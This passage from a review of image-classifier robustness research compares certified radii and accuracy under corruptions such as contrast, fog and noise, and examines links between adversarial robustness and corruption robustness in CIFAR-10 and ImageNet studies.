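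Contrast has by far the smallest radius of these four corruptions on every dataset. Brightness has about the same radius as JPEG compression on the CIFAR datasets and a clearly smaller one on ImageNet. Gaussian noise barely reduces the average radius on CIFAR-10 but cuts it by more than 40% on ImageNet, where the corruption is harsher. Two stronger training methods gave larger radii on CIFAR-10, but contrast still had the smallest of all 15 corruption types.

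A small radius doesn't prove that an attack would succeed, because the true distance to an error may be larger. The averages also count each misclassified picture as having a radius of 0, so a low average can reflect lower accuracy, smaller radii on correctly classified pictures, or both. If correctly classified pictures kept their usual radii, accuracy on low-contrast pictures would have had to fall to 30% of its normal level on CIFAR-10 and under 5% on ImageNet to produce these averages. Lower accuracy probably explains part of the drop, since Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network classified only 19.4% of low-contrast pictures correctly at severity 5.

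The radii also shrink more than the pictures' contrast does. Averaged over the five severity levels, contrast falls to 42% of its original value on CIFAR-10 and 21% on ImageNet, while the average radius falls to 30% of its usual size on CIFAR-10 and about 5% on ImageNet. The smoothing may make this worse, because it adds the same amount of noise to a much fainter picture.

Sun and colleagues also tried adapting the CIFAR-10 network once, on 500 corrupted pictures, before measuring the radii. The average radius on contrast fell from 0.137 to 0.133 with batch statistics and to 0.132 with TENT. They think 500 pictures were too few. But batches of 200 greatly improved accuracy in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, so the number of pictures is probably not the only reason. The smoothing noise could be another, because normalisation cannot remove it from an individual picture.

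### Coarse structure and fine detail

One explanation for the damage from low contrast involves the scale of the patterns that a corruption changes. A whole picture, like a block in JPEG compression, is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and form its coarse structure, such as large areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form fine detail.

Coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones in most photographs, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. Noise therefore hides fine detail more than coarse structure. A network trained on noisy images can learn to rely on coarse structure, which would help it with noise but make it vulnerable to corruptions that change that structure. Adversarial training may have a similar effect, since Ford and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced accuracy on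 images with corrupted contrast.

Sun and colleagues divided the corruptions into three groups by the frequencies they mainly change. On CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.435 for the fine-detail group (noise, pixelation and JPEG compression), 0.353 for the middle group (blur and elastic distortion) and 0.301 for the coarse group (brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow). The groups ranked in the same order on ImageNet.

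Sun and colleagues also used a more controlled test from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019). They added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with the same total strength, and measured the radii again. The average radius stayed below 0.3 for coarse and medium waves but was much larger for fine ones. This is good evidence that these smoothed networks are more sensitive to coarse changes than to fine ones.

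It is weaker evidence about contrast and brightness, because neither corruption adds a wave of this kind. Brightness mostly adds a constant, which is the coarsest possible change. Contrast is in the same coarse group, yet its average radius on CIFAR-10 is only 0.137, compared with 0.439 for brightness. The other corruptions in the group fall between these two, at 0.394 for snow, 0.347 for frost and 0.187 for fog, so the group average of 0.301 obscures large differences.

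Lowering contrast also weakens fine detail and coarse structure in equal proportion, because it shrinks every wave in the picture by the same factor c. The change is mostly in coarse structure only because photographs are mostly coarse structure. For contrast, fog and brightness, the loss of differences between pixels fits the radii better than the frequency of the change does.

If reliance on a narrow range of frequencies were the main problem, training on changes at all frequencies should help. Sun and colleagues tried this with FourierMix, which randomly alters the strength and position of the waves in each training picture. FourierMix alone raised the average radius for contrast on CIFAR-10 from 0.137 to 0.160. Adding a training rule that favors similar predictions on different versions of a picture raised it to 0.220. With both changes, the radius on uncorrupted pictures also grew, from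 0.461 to 0.535. Contrast improved proportionally more, but it still had the smallest radius of any corruption type.

### Contrast as an exception among adversarially trained networks

Comparing many network designs is another way to test the frequency explanation. If resisting attacks makes a network worse at handling coarse changes, the designs that resist attacks best should do worst on the coarse corruptions.

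In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 network designs with the same recipe and a budget of 8/255. They compared each network's accuracy under attack on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images with its accuracy on unattacked corrupted images. The table gives rank correlations at severity 5 for two versions of an iterative attack.

| Corruption | Attack budget 3/255 | Attack budget 8/255 |
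|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Brightness | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| Fog | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| Contrast | −0.555 | −0.574 |

For 14 of the 15 corruption types, all except contrast, designs that resisted attacks better also classified corrupted pictures better. This fits the idea that resisting attacks can reduce accuracy on low-contrast pictures, but not the idea that it does so for coarse corruptions in general. The correlations were about 0.98 or higher for brightness, frost and snow, and strongly positive even for fog, which washes out the picture as low contrast does.

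The correlation for contrast may partly reflect the networks' low accuracy. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe them as no longer robust to fog or contrast at severity 5, which on CIFAR leaves only 15% of the original contrast. When most networks have low accuracy, small differences can determine their order. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of those differences, so the best design on contrast could have been ahead by two points or twenty. Repeating the comparison at severity 3 would help show whether low accuracy contributes to the correlation.

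The high correlations for the other types are also less informative than they look. The designs ranged from very weak to strong, and the strong ones tended to do better at everything. Accuracy on uncorrupted images without an attack correlated at 0.985 with accuracy under attack. This close link depends on the training, since the correlation was only 0.32 in an earlier benchmark where the same designs had ordinary training.

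Li and colleagues, however, compared networks trained in many different ways on CIFAR-10 and found no clear correlation between robust accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on changed pictures that were not attacked. They attribute this to differences in how much accuracy each training method gives up for resistance to attacks. Choosing a design that resists attacks may therefore improve accuracy on most corruptions if the training stays the same, but this may not hold when choosing a training method.

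### Resistance to corruption without resistance to attack

Networks designed to handle corruption show most clearly that a network can have one of the two kinds of robustness without the other. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test two leading methods for building such networks. The table compares them with a standard adversarially trained network, again averaging results across the corruptions and the new picture collections.

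| Network | Ordinary pictures, no attack | Changed pictures, no attack | Ordinary pictures, under attack | Changed pictures, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The two networks designed to handle corruption were 16 to 19 points more accurate on corrupted images than the adversarially trained one, but they had almost no resistance to attack. High accuracy on corrupted images therefore doesn't mean those images are hard to attack, at least with a budget of 8/255.

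Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of separation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained vision transformers whose narrow layer just before the final decision had to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes with two, three, five or ten numbers.

Each class has a direction in this layer, and its score depends on how far the picture's representation points that way. Because the layer has fewer numbers than there are classes, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a push towards one class also changes the scores of others. Stevinson and colleagues call this interference and argue that attackers can exploit it. For example, if class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), a push from class 1 to class 2 moves the representation along (−1, 1). The score of class 3 then stays the same if its direction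 is (1, 1) and falls if its direction is (1, −1).

They tested the networks on uncorrupted pictures, on corrupted pictures, and on uncorrupted pictures under an attack with a budget of 2/255. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Numbers in the narrow layer | Uncorrupted | Corrupted | Under attack | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 85% |
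| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 80% |

As the layer narrowed, accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by 27 percentage points, while accuracy under attack fell by only about 2. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attack does not result only from reduced capacity. But accuracy under attack started at 13.8%, so it had little room to fall. The relative drops are closer but still clearly different, at 35% on corrupted pictures and 17% under attack.

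The results also don't show that more interference makes these image networks easier to attack. The attack overturned a slightly lower share of correct predictions with the narrowest layer. But in a simpler artificial task, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes sharing two numbers rose from two to eight. For the image networks, the evidence is stronger for the pattern of the attacks than for their success rate. The predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer held two numbers, but only 0.16 when it held ten. A smaller attack budget would make it easier to see whether interference also affects how often attacks succeed.

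Stevinson and colleagues average their results over the 15 corruption types, so they don't show whether contrast behaves differently from noise. They also attacked the image-processing part of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, but only to examine how its internal features changed. None of the four studies, by Stevinson, Li, Sun and Wu and their colleagues, gives attack results by corruption type for a multimodal model (one that works with both pictures and text), so they cannot show whether low contrast would also help an attacker against such a model.
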